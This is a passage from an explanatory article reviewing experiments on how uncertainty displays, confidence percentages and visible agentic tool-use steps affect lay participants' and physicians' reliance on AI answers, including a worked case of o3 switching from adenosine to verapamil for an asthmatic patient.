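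Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading words by uncertainty reassures readers about parts of an answer. That seems plausible, because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays unmarked even when its main claim is false. The shading can also understate doubt about a single word, because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of its pieces. If a drug's name has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the model has a 24% chance of writing that name, but the display would show an uncertainty of 38%, not 76%. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

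By contrast, people who saw a diagram marking the reasoning steps searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no display, and they opened the AI's links less often. The researchers worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. A milder reading is possible, because people with the diagram searched for 33.9% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, so they may have skipped searches mainly when the AI was right. Even so, they caught no more errors than people who saw no display.

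Both the diagram and the single percentage made people less sure of their own final answers. "At around 50%, I had to really dig," said one participant who saw the percentage. But searching harder did not always help. Another participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, since each display also used its own picture and two used different sources of confidence. The researchers didn't try to correct the model's overconfidence for the whole-answer percentage or the shaded words, because they wanted to show what users of current systems might see. Better calibrated numbers might have worked better.

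### Would clinicians react in the same way?

Both Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues chose questions that their participants could not answer from memory, so people had little besides a web search to check the AI's answer against. The participants in Steyvers' multiple-choice experiments were in a similar position. They followed the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

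A cardiologist who reads "I'm not sure" beside an answer about heart failure has more knowledge to draw on than a lay participant, so the phrase could lead to a better decision and not just a more cautious one. But clinicians often consult a language model about topics outside their field, as many OpenEvidence users do. In those cases a doctor may behave more like the lay participants, but with less time. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on each question and had no other tasks to attend to.

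In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese medical students who saw ChatGPT-4o's probabilities seemed to become warier in general, as the lay participants did, without getting better at telling which answers to doubt.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied how physicians react to another kind of openness, in which a model shows the steps it takes. An agentic model can use tools as it works, such as a literature search, an image analyser or a clinical calculator. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3, which showed the user these steps, with the same model without tools and with the older GPT-4o. They divided 315 cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks, among three US physicians. For each case, the physician ranked the three final answers by how willing they were to adopt them.

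The researchers counted a first place as trust and anything lower as distrust.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35% | 22% |
| Wrong answers ranked first (overreliance) | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first (underreliance) | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

Much of the large difference in underreliance comes from the scoring, because only one answer can come first. Whenever both versions of o3 were right, at least one correct answer had to count as underreliance, and the physicians usually preferred the version with tools. The scoring also inflates overreliance, because the physicians had to put some answer first even when both versions were wrong, as they were in at least 130 cases. The gap between 23.9% and 27.4% could easily be due to chance, and the significance test that Yan and colleagues report combines both kinds of error. The physicians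 also treated no patients and saw no confidence scores, so these rates are not comparable with those of the dermatologists or nurses who made decisions with AI advice.

Physicians approved of the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases. In 119 of those, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines, and in 66 it was that the model corrected itself. In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Both versions of o3 began with adenosine, the standard treatment. The version with tools then looked up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline that advised against it, and switched to verapamil, the right answer. A physician could check the guideline behind that doubt, which isn't possible when a model gives only "I'm not sure" or "70%".

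A model can also show too much doubt. In 21 of the 50 cases in which physicians rejected the reasoning, the model kept searching and criticising its own work without getting any closer to a diagnosis. The physicians found these accounts unreliable and slow to read. In another 15, the model found relevant evidence but misapplied it, so a citation alone did not guarantee sound reasoning.

The version with tools also gave better answers, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from seeing the steps. Doctors may not be able to see such steps anyway. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because more recent models don't show which tools they call. A doctor who asked one of those newer models about the woman with asthma might see "verapamil" but not the search that ruled out adenosine.
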